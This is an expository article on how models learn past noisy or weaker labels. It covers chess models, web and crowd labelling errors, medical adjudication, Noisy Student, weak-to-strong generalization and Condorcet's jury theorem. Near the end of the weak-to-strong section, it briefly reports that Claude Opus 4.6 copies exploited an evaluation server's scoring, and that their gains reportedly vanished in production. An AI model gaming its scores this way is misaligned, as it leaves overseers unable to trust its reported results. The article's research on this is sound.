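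To determine its rating, each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. At higher temperatures, their advantage over the players they were trained on disappeared, as the theorem predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

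They also had Stockfish evaluate the moves of the model trained on players up to 1000, using positions from 100 of its games:

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice | Moves in Stockfish's top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 56.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 60.37% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 66.86% |

The average gain in winning chances was only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was over 5. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably well but lose games through occasional blunders, which a vote would remove.

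The researchers hypothesize that the third model failed because the moves it learned from were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 may not resemble a stronger player who makes random mistakes, because players at that level share more of their mistakes. To test this, the researchers measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least in the group rated up to 1500.

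This evidence supports the hypothesis but isn't conclusive. Most positions common enough to measure come from openings and endgames, and opening moves can vary because of players' taste as well as their errors. There are also only three models to compare. The models' own limits could also explain their ratings. All three are the same size and play without being given the board position, so a rating of about 1500 may be the best such a model can reach after this much training. Training a model on games by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

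In the first of two smaller experiments, a simulation, five artificial experts labelled points using distorted versions of the true rule. A linear model outperformed the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In the second, language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0 more accurately at lower temperatures. Concentrating on the most probable answer therefore helped, but the experiment does not show whether the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text, because it did not measure those people's accuracy.

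Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The vote can also suppress unusual insight. If only one player in twenty finds the winning move and most of the others agree on a safe one, a model at low temperature will play the safe move.

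## How random human labelling errors are

Stopping early, voting and lowering the temperature recover the true label only where it is the most common one. Random errors leave the true label the most common for every kind of input, even at high noise rates. Most of the experiments described so far used errors of this kind, which the researchers made by changing labels at random. Two groups have compared artificial errors with real ones at the same noise rate. One found that the real errors did less harm, and the other found that they did more.

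### Errors from image searches

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected real labelling errors from the web. They ran Google image searches for the classes in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes from ImageNet) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people then judged whether each of the 212,588 images showed the class it was filed under, and about 67,000 did not.

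The researchers used these images to build training sets with noise rates from 0% to 80%. For a rate of 40%, they removed 40% of the correctly labelled images in each class and put wrongly labelled web images in their place. For the artificial version, they kept the original images and changed 40% of the labels to other classes at random. They then trained a large image network, Inception-ResNet-v2, on each set, starting either from random weights or from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy on clean images at a noise rate of 40%, both at its best point during training and at the end:

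| Dataset and starting point | Artificial errors, best | Artificial errors, end | Web errors, best | Web errors, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ImageNet, random weights | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, random weights | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

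At the end of training, the networks with web errors were 11 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those with artificial errors. The gap grows with the noise rate. In an example from *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020), a network trained on Stanford Cars at 60% noise reached 66% accuracy with web errors and 9% with artificial ones. But at its peak accuracy, the pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet did slightly better with artificial errors, so in that case the artificial errors reduced accuracy more only later, as the network memorised them.

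A network might have learned to tell web images from the original ones and so avoided some of the harm from wrong labels. To check this, Jiang's group built other training sets in which every image came from the web, including the correctly labelled ones. Accuracy again varied much less with the noise rate than it did with artificial errors.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones in appearance or meaning. A search for "ladybug", for example, also returns flies and other bugs. Another, simpler reason may be that Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so its test set has few or no flies for the network to mistake for ladybugs. An artificial error might label a real ladybug as a hotdog, which contradicts the correct labels on other ladybugs. This explanation fits Rolnick's finding that randomly labelled images from a different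 dataset did only about half as much harm as mislabelled images from the same one.

Web errors were also harder to counteract. On Stanford Cars, accuracy hardly fell after its peak, so stopping training early would have barely improved it. The researchers' own training method, MentorMix, favours examples whose labels the network already predicts with high probability, and it blends pairs of images. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, MentorMix raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points when the errors were artificial but by only 2.4 points when they came from the web.

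### Errors by human annotators

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid people to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which already had reliable labels. For CIFAR-10, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each of the 50,000 images. On average, about 18% of their labels were wrong.

The researchers made several training sets from these labels. One used the majority label for each image and another used a single worker's label. A third, the "worst" set, used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one. They then calculated the noise matrix of each set and used it to generate artificial errors. The human and artificial versions therefore had the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, and differed only in which images were mislabelled. A 34-layer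 residual network trained on them in the ordinary way gave these results:

| Training labels | Labels wrong | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, artificial errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10, worst set | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40.20% | 55.50% | 56.70% |

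With clean labels, the network reached 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Artificial errors in 9% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while the same number of human errors lowered it by more than 5. The worst set of human labels is somewhat contrived, because the researchers used the true labels to pick out the errors, but the other two CIFAR-10 sets show clear gaps without this selection. On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between training runs.

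Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended on the image by dividing each class into five groups of similar images and comparing the labels each group received. The labelling patterns differed significantly between groups in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but in only about half of the CIFAR-100 classes. That may be why human errors did little extra harm on CIFAR-100, although the test also had less data to detect differences there, with 500 images per class instead of 5,000.

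If the three workers who labelled each image had made independent errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, a majority vote would have left about 6% of the labels wrong, but it left 9%. All three would also have agreed on the same wrong label for only three or four images in the whole dataset. The published rates imply that this happened for roughly 240, though the figures for one batch of images are slightly inconsistent. Some of the excess comes from confusion between whole classes, such as trucks and automobiles, rather than from particular images. The vote still halved the noise rate, so many of the errors must have been individual slips. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* gave a similar account of crowd labels in 2025.

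Even the worst set of human labels contained most of the information needed to classify CIFAR-10 correctly. DivideMix, a training method that uses two networks to pick out labels that are probably correct and treats the remaining images as unlabelled, reached 92.56% on that set, compared with 93.55% for artificial errors. Li and colleagues observed that such methods are usually less effective on realistic errors than on random ones, but here the difference was only about one percentage point. Ordinary training seems to have lost so much accuracy because the network memorised the wrong labels. Wei's group found that the network memorised human errors more readily than artificial ones, which they attribute to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images.

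Some CIFAR-100 classes fail the plurality condition. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong. A network that learns these labels perfectly will misclassify most images in each class, unless it can identify a subgroup of images for which the correct label is the most common.

Not every label counted as an error is a mistake. Some CIFAR-100 photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to label these "man". They used "man" more than 750 times, although only 500 images officially belong to that class.

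### Why the two comparisons disagree

The workers had to choose from a fixed list of classes. A worker who couldn't identify a blurred truck had to pick another class, probably the one it most resembled. Every error therefore labelled an image of one class as another class that the network also had to learn. By contrast, many web errors involved objects that belonged to none of the classes.

Jiang's group also spread their artificial errors evenly over all the classes, so their comparison changed the images, the confusions between classes and the choice of mislabelled images at once. Wei's group kept the images and the confusions the same, so their results isolate the effect of errors that depend on the individual image. The result from Jiang's group is a good guide to datasets assembled by keyword search, but it does not show that human errors are milder than random ones.

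As with the barred sevens, errors concentrated on one kind of image can do more harm than the same number scattered at random. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 trucks, and labellers often mistake pickup trucks for automobiles:

| Kind of truck | Images | Labelled "automobile" | Most common label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pickups | 200 | 120 (60%) | Automobile |
| All others | 800 | 80 (10%) | Truck |
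| Total | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | Truck |

A model that can recognise pickups will call all of them automobiles. It corrects the 80 errors on other trucks, but it also misclassifies the 80 pickups that had the right label. Its error rate on trucks is 20%, the same as in its training labels.

Collecting more labels for each image makes the majority vote less accurate when each labeller is more likely than not to make the same mistake. If every labeller has an independent 60% chance of mistaking a pickup for an automobile, the majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three labellers and 85% of the time with 25.

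### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu and colleagues worked out how well any method can do when the errors depend on the input. Their analysis uses a quantity called relative signal strength, which compares how clearly the given labels favour one class with how clearly the true labels do. For a particular input, let tⱼ be the true probability of class j and qⱼ its share of the given labels. The relative signal strength is

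minⱼ (maxᵢ qᵢ − qⱼ) / (maxᵢ tᵢ − tⱼ)

The numerator is the lead of the most common label over class j, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over j. The minimum picks out the class for which the labels' lead has shrunk most. (A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite, so it never sets the minimum.)

For the ordinary trucks in the example, 90% of the labels are "truck" and 10% are "automobile", while the true split is 100% to 0%, so the strength is 0.8. For pickups, "automobile" is the most common label, so the numerator for "automobile" is zero, which makes the strength zero. The strength is zero whenever the most common label is wrong. With two classes and random errors at a rate η, the strength is 1 − 2η at every input, the same factor by which the gaps shrank in Angluin and Laird's customs example.

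Suppose the strength exceeds some value κ for all but a fraction ε of the inputs. Zhu's group proved two results about a classifier's excess error, which is its error rate on true labels minus the lowest possible rate. In these results, K is the number of classes and n is the number of training examples.

- For every learning method, there are problems of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least ε(K − 1)/K, plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).
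- A learner that ignores the noise, and simply picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest given labels, has an expected excess error of at most ε plus a term of roughly √(V/n)/κ. V measures the capacity of the set of classifiers it can choose from.

More data reduces the terms that contain n. If κ is halved, the learner needs about four times as many examples to reach the same level. But no amount of data removes the terms that contain ε. In a two-class problem where the most common label is wrong for 20% of inputs, no method can guarantee an excess error below 10%. With enough data, ignoring the noise guarantees an excess error of at most about 20%. The two figures differ because a learner that knew which inputs had unreliable labels could guess on those and get half of them right.

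No method can do better in general, because the labels are consistent with more than one set of correct answers, as they were when most 3s were labelled "4". A method would need information from outside the labels, such as an expert's opinion on a few pickups, to tell which set is correct.

The result that favours ignoring the noise assumes that the learner's set of classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels. Like Angluin and Laird's theorem, it also assumes limited capacity, so it doesn't cover a large network that memorises its labels. That probably explains why special methods for noisy labels beat ordinary training by up to 15 points in Wei's experiments on CIFAR-10. Zhu's group avoided memorisation by training only a linear classifier, as described earlier. They didn't correct for noise, and they report state-of-the-art results on Wei's human-labelled datasets.

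### Errors that experts found only by discussion

If the most common label can be wrong, researchers need another way to establish the truth. In medicine they often use adjudication, in which experts discuss a case until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much adjudication changes the labels for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the experiments with one network output per doctor. Three retinal specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on the five-point scale, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on.

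The individual specialists detected 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse. The majority of the three detected 88.1%. The other 25 of the 210 cases (11.9%) were identified only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of those as showing no disease. False alarms were rare, at under 1% for each specialist. Discussion raised the majority's grade for 97 images and lowered it for 16, so most of the original errors were grades that were too low.

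The specialists' misses may still have been independent. If they were, the majority should have detected about 87% of the cases, which is close to the actual figure. But when all three specialists gave an image the same wrong grade, they never discussed it, and their error became part of the consensus. These shared errors would be the clearest evidence that the misses were not independent, but they cannot be identified from the data.

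Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists, and a retinal specialist identified the likely cause of each of the 193 differences. The three most common causes were:

| Cause | Ophthalmologists' grade too low | Ophthalmologists' grade too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 63 | 6 |
| Confused an image artefact with a sign of disease | 6 | 33 |
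| Confused a haemorrhage with a microaneurysm | 16 | 14 |

Confusions between haemorrhages and microaneurysms went in both directions about equally often, so they would largely cancel in an average over many images. The other two kinds of error went mostly in one direction. Artefacts often came from dust or a flaw in the lens, which left similar marks on many images. A network could learn to associate those marks with disease if they were repeatedly labelled as disease in the training data.

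Krause's group trained a network on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used adjudicated grades for another 3,737 to choose its settings. They measured agreement with the consensus by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.84, the individual ophthalmologists 0.80 to 0.84, and the ophthalmologists' majority 0.87. So with real medical labels the network was about as good as a single doctor, whereas Guan's digit network made only about a tenth as many errors as its labels. The comparison is a little unfair to the medical network, because the researchers had set it to detect as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. It detected 97.1% of moderate or worse cases.

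Adjudication also cannot reveal a sign of disease that the photograph doesn't show. Doctors generally need stereoscopic images or a depth scan to diagnose diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The specialists had only flat photographs, so they looked for fatty deposits near the centre. At first they disagreed about how near the deposits had to be. For the 1,813 images they settled on one disc diameter (the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), but the standard for the 3,737 tuning images was two disc diameters. Discussion can get experts to apply one rule consistently, but it cannot show that the rule is right. If the rule is wrong, applying it consistently turns scattered disagreements into a consistent error, which a network can learn more easily.

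## Students trained on the labels of a weaker model

A teacher model that always gives its most probable answer repeats the same mistake whenever it sees the same input, so its errors are not random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that common theories of label noise therefore don't apply, because they assume that a random process corrupts the labels. In practice, students are often more accurate than their teachers, although a student with enough data and capacity could learn to reproduce all of its teacher's answers, including the errors, and would then be exactly as accurate. Researchers can identify which errors a student copied by comparing both models' answers with the true labels.

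### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a network's own labels to train a better network:

1. Train a teacher on ImageNet and its human labels.
2. Let the teacher label images from another collection of about 300 million. Xie and colleagues kept 81 million different images that seemed to fit one of ImageNet's classes.
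3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on both sets of images, with noise added.
4. Make the student the new teacher, and repeat.

The noise here is random distortion of the images, dropout, and a similar method that skips whole layers at random, not label noise. The teacher labels the undistorted image, and the student has to reach the same answer from a distorted one, so it learns to give different versions of an image the same label.

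After three rounds the student reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while the same network trained only on ImageNet reached 85.5%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult images, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

The student also trained on ImageNet's human labels, which could counteract the teacher's errors, so this is not a pure case of a student exceeding its labels. Xie and colleagues finished training with a short phase on the human-labeled images alone. Kaplun's group ran a cleaner test by training students only on labels that other networks had produced, but those teachers' errors came from random noise that the researchers had added.

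### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, removed the true labels from the student's training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiments use pretrained models, which have already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune them, which means training them further on one task:

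1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels for half of the data. This is the teacher.
2. Use the teacher to label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger model on the teacher's labels alone. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

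A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In an ImageNet experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, which was 56.6% accurate. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a network pretrained on images without labels. The student reached 64.2%, and its ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between teacher and ceiling, or 41.5%.

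The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. With ordinary fine-tuning, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, each with two possible answers | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students |
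| Best move in a chess puzzle | Near zero with the smallest teachers, more than 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never more than 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it on chess. Fine-tuning on labels from much weaker teachers made some chess students worse than they were before fine-tuning. The language results may overstate how much of the gap students can recover, because the pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because DINO was pretrained without labels.

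### How many errors the students copied

A student that was always right would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. If it agrees more often than that, it must have copied errors. Here is an invented example with 100 two-answer questions:

| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher right (70) | 65 | 5 |
| Teacher wrong (30) | 18 | 12 |

The student answers 65 + 12 = 77 questions correctly, seven more than its teacher. It agrees with the teacher on 83 questions, including 18 of the teacher's 30 errors. Burns and colleagues also found high agreement on all three types of task, often well above the teacher's accuracy.

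Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, because larger networks have more capacity to reproduce errors, and in Northcutt's study of test sets they agreed with wrong labels more often. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there is little fine-tuning data.

To separate the pattern of the errors from their number, they built a case in which copying was easy. They took a language model's internal representation of each question in SciQ, a set of science questions. The representation is a long list of numbers. The teacher was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list, and the student was a linear classifier that could use all of it, so the student could reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three sets of labels:

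- With the teacher's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher.
- With true labels that they had flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's, the student was much more accurate than its labels.
- With a teacher's labels plus random flips, the student recovered roughly the accuracy of the teacher's original labels.

In the last case, the random errors cancelled out but the systematic ones remained, so a single student behaved as the first two views both predict.

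The team also tested several patterns of error on the language tasks, always with the same number of wrong labels. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the wrong labels all fell on the longest questions, students learned the errors quickly. The results with a real teacher's errors were between these two, with students often improving at first and then beginning to copy the errors.

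When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often started to fall before the student had seen all the training data once. The student was learning a general pattern in the teacher's mistakes. It cannot have been memorising individual labels, as the image networks did in the early-stopping experiments, because it had not yet seen any example twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires true labels, and stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels peaked recovered about 10 points less. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from error bounds, that students should not train too long on a weak teacher's labels.

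### Why the true pattern can be easier to learn

Burns and colleagues explain the gain by what the student already knows. Suppose the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones:

1. Pretraining on text has already given the student an internal representation of praise and complaint.
2. Most of the teacher's labels fit that distinction, so a small change to the student's parameters is enough to account for them.
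3. The teacher's errors come from cruder cues, such as particular words. The student may not represent these cues as prominently, and needs more training to fit them.
4. If training ends before then, the student answers according to praise and complaint, and corrects many of the teacher's errors.

EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, compares this to Bayesian reasoning. The labels fit the teacher's rule better than the true one, but the student starts with a strong prior for the true one. If this is right, the student will eventually lose its advantage with enough labels, because each label on which the two rules differ is evidence for the teacher's.

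Measurements of the students' internal representations support the first part of the explanation. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these representations, using true labels. The classifiers' average accuracy was 72% before the students were fine-tuned on the teacher's labels and 78% afterward, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on true labels. So training on partly wrong labels made the true labels easier to recover from the representations, even though the students' own answers were less than 78% accurate.

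They also tried to strengthen the student's prior by training it partly on its own answers. Their confidence loss replaces each label with a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer rose to 0.75. If the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and the student's rounded answer is correct, the new target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. But if the student has already adopted an error, training on its own answers reinforces it.

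Other explanations don't rely on early stopping or a particular loss. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simple nonlinear model, a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own pretraining. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reports that in linear regression, the student inherits all of the teacher's error in the patterns it learns and filters out much of the rest of that error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a teacher at 70% and ends at 75%. It proposes that this happens because the two models have learned different things, so some of the gain is ordinary learning from the teacher.

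### A theorem about correct neighbours

Lang and colleagues analyse a different mechanism, in which correct labels on similar inputs override wrong ones. Their example is a teacher that labels film reviews by a crude rule. It calls a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. Take a negative review that happens to contain "incredible":

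1. The teacher labels it positive.
2. Other reviews with nearly the same meaning contain "horrible" instead, and the teacher labels those correctly.
3. A student that represents reviews by their meaning gives all of them the same answer.
4. If the student copied the error, it would contradict the correct labels on the similar reviews. Its training loss is lower if it corrects the error.

A student that only counts words, however, can copy the teacher perfectly by giving a large weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring every other word.

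The theorem considers all the inputs that share one true label and have a label from the teacher. It makes four assumptions:

- The teacher's error rate on these inputs, α, is above zero and below one half.
- Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same answer as the input itself.
- Wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Take any set of correctly labelled inputs that some possible student classifies correctly and robustly, and suppose it makes up a share u of all the correctly labelled ones. If u exceeds a threshold q, the set's neighbours must include more than a share c·u of the wrongly labelled inputs. The threshold has to be below ¾(1 − 2α). Lang and colleagues call this property expansion.
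- The share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] · N

where D is the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and N is the share at which it is not robust.

Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, c is 0.9, and a student that is robust everywhere disagrees with the teacher on 15% of inputs. The student's error rate is then at most 15% + 20% × (1 − 1.35) = 8%. If c were zero, the bound would be 35%, the sum of the teacher's error rate and the rate of disagreement. When c is 0.9, no student that is robust everywhere can copy this teacher exactly, because a perfect copy would have D = 0 and an error rate of 20%, but the bound would be −7%.

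Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews from IMDb. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that represents texts by their meaning, and language models generated the paraphrases. The student's error rates below are the worst of five training runs:

| True label | Measured c | Teacher's error | Upper bound on student's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
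| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

(The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.)

The student corrected most of its teacher's errors on negative reviews. It did slightly worse than the teacher on positive reviews, where the wrongly labelled ones had fewer correctly labelled neighbours. The theorem had not guaranteed an improvement there. The student also learned to classify reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones.

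This result comes from one dataset and one very simple teacher. Lang and colleagues could not check every set of reviews, so they estimated c from the students they had trained, and the true value may be lower. If a wrongly labelled input has only wrongly labelled neighbours, c is zero and the theorem does not rule out the student learning the errors. Drory's clusters of similar images with the same wrong label were close to this case, and his networks learned the errors.

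An inequality from Charikar and colleagues (2024) links the gain directly to disagreement. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) presents it,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 7 plus the remainder. Results of this kind often assume that the true function is among those the student can represent, and they don't explain why a larger student is usually needed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that theories of this general sort typically give no guarantee that practical training will produce the gain.

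Researchers have not settled whether the student needs any advantage over its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories give the student more capacity, stronger or different regularisation, or early stopping. The paper instead studies a linear teacher and student of the same kind, trains the student to convergence, and examines how the result depends on the number of examples the teacher labels.

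### Where the gain disappears

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered only 0.2% of the gap, and training with the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original questions. They warn that their main experiments may therefore be too optimistic. The students in those experiments had no special training in predicting a smaller model's answers, whereas language models learn from human text, so human errors may be much easier for them to predict.

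A change in the type of data can also remove the gain. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the student is then often less accurate than its teachers after ordinary weak-to-strong training. Their remedy, in line with the third view, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each while training the student. The more accurate teachers received more weight. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies data in which an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right answer, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

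The basic effect has replicated more reliably than the methods for increasing it. In EleutherAI's experiments, a student with 8 billion parameters outperformed its 0.5-billion-parameter teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but its average advantage was not statistically significant. Neither relabelling the data with the student and training a fresh copy nor removing the most suspicious labels brought consistent improvement. These models were much closer in size than the pairs for which Burns and colleagues had reported the largest benefit, so this is only a partial failure to replicate. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the confidence loss with a GPT-2 teacher gave a recovery of 61% on SciQ but −11% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, meaning the student did worse there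 than its teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a positive recovery on both.

In 2026, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and recovered 97% on a chat dataset. The copies had access to an evaluation server. Calculating the share recovered requires true labels, so feedback from those labels probably guided the copies' choice of method, even though the student never trained on them. In its technical account, Anthropic reports that the copies also exploited the scoring in unexpected ways, and stresses the need for measures that they can improve without overfitting. The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

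## How many independent sources there are

A vote removes errors only if the voters make different errors. If a thousand labels for the same kind of input come from labellers who all learned from one textbook or copied each other, they may average out error no better than ten independent labels. Mathematicians and political theorists studied this problem long before machine learning, because it also affects how far people can trust a jury or an electorate.

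### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two assumptions:

- Every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than one half.
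- The members are right or wrong independently of one another.

The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%.

Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the majority's accuracy for n members as

Σₕ [n! / (h!(n − h)!)] · pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ

where h runs from (n + 1)/2 to n. Each term is the probability that exactly h members are right. For five sources that are each right 70% of the time, the terms for three, four and five are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 101 sources that are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

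By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p as the group grows. Since p is above one half, the correct answer has the majority in the limit.

Adding two sources to a group of three, all right 70% of the time, raises the accuracy of the majority vote from 78.4% to 83.7%. The new votes change the outcome only if the first three split two to one and both new votes match the minority. They correct a wrong majority with probability 18.9% × 49%, or 9.3%, and overturn a right one with probability 44.1% × 9%, or 4.0%. At any group size, corrections and reversals occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, where p is the accuracy of each source, so adding two sources helps whenever p is above 50%.

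When p, the probability that each source is right, is below one half, adding sources turns a correct majority wrong more often than it corrects a wrong one, so the majority becomes less accurate. If each source is right 40% of the time, the majority of five independent sources is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes a formula for how many weaker sources can replace a few stronger ones. By this formula, a group of sources with 60% accuracy has to be about 4.6 times as large as a group with 70% accuracy, so 23 of the weaker sources are about as good as five of the stronger. If the sources are not equally accurate, an average accuracy above one half is enough to make the majority reliable in a very large group, but may not be in a small one. For example, if one source is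 always right and two are right 28% of the time, the average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only a plurality of the votes to win. Suppose each source picks the right answer out of four 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. Every source is wrong more often than right, but with 100 independent sources the most common answer is correct about 99% of the time. Random label errors cancel for the same reason, and both effects depend heavily on the errors being independent.

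### The effective number of sources

Count each source's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of this number is p(1 − p), or v for short. Suppose every pair of sources has the same correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρv. To find the variance of the group's average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n²:

[nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = (v/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

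The average of k independent sources has a variance of v/k. The correlated group therefore averages out error as well as k independent sources, where

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of sources. Even a weak correlation limits it severely:

| Number of sources | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
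| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If the sources' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging a thousand sources reduces error about as much as averaging ten independent ones, and averaging a million would do hardly any better.

The effective number stays low because every new source is correlated with all the existing ones. If each source is correlated with only a few others, a large group still has a large effective number. For example, a million people in households of four whose members always agree are equivalent to 250,000 independent people. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that Condorcet's limit still holds when voters are not independent, as long as the average covariance between them is small enough.

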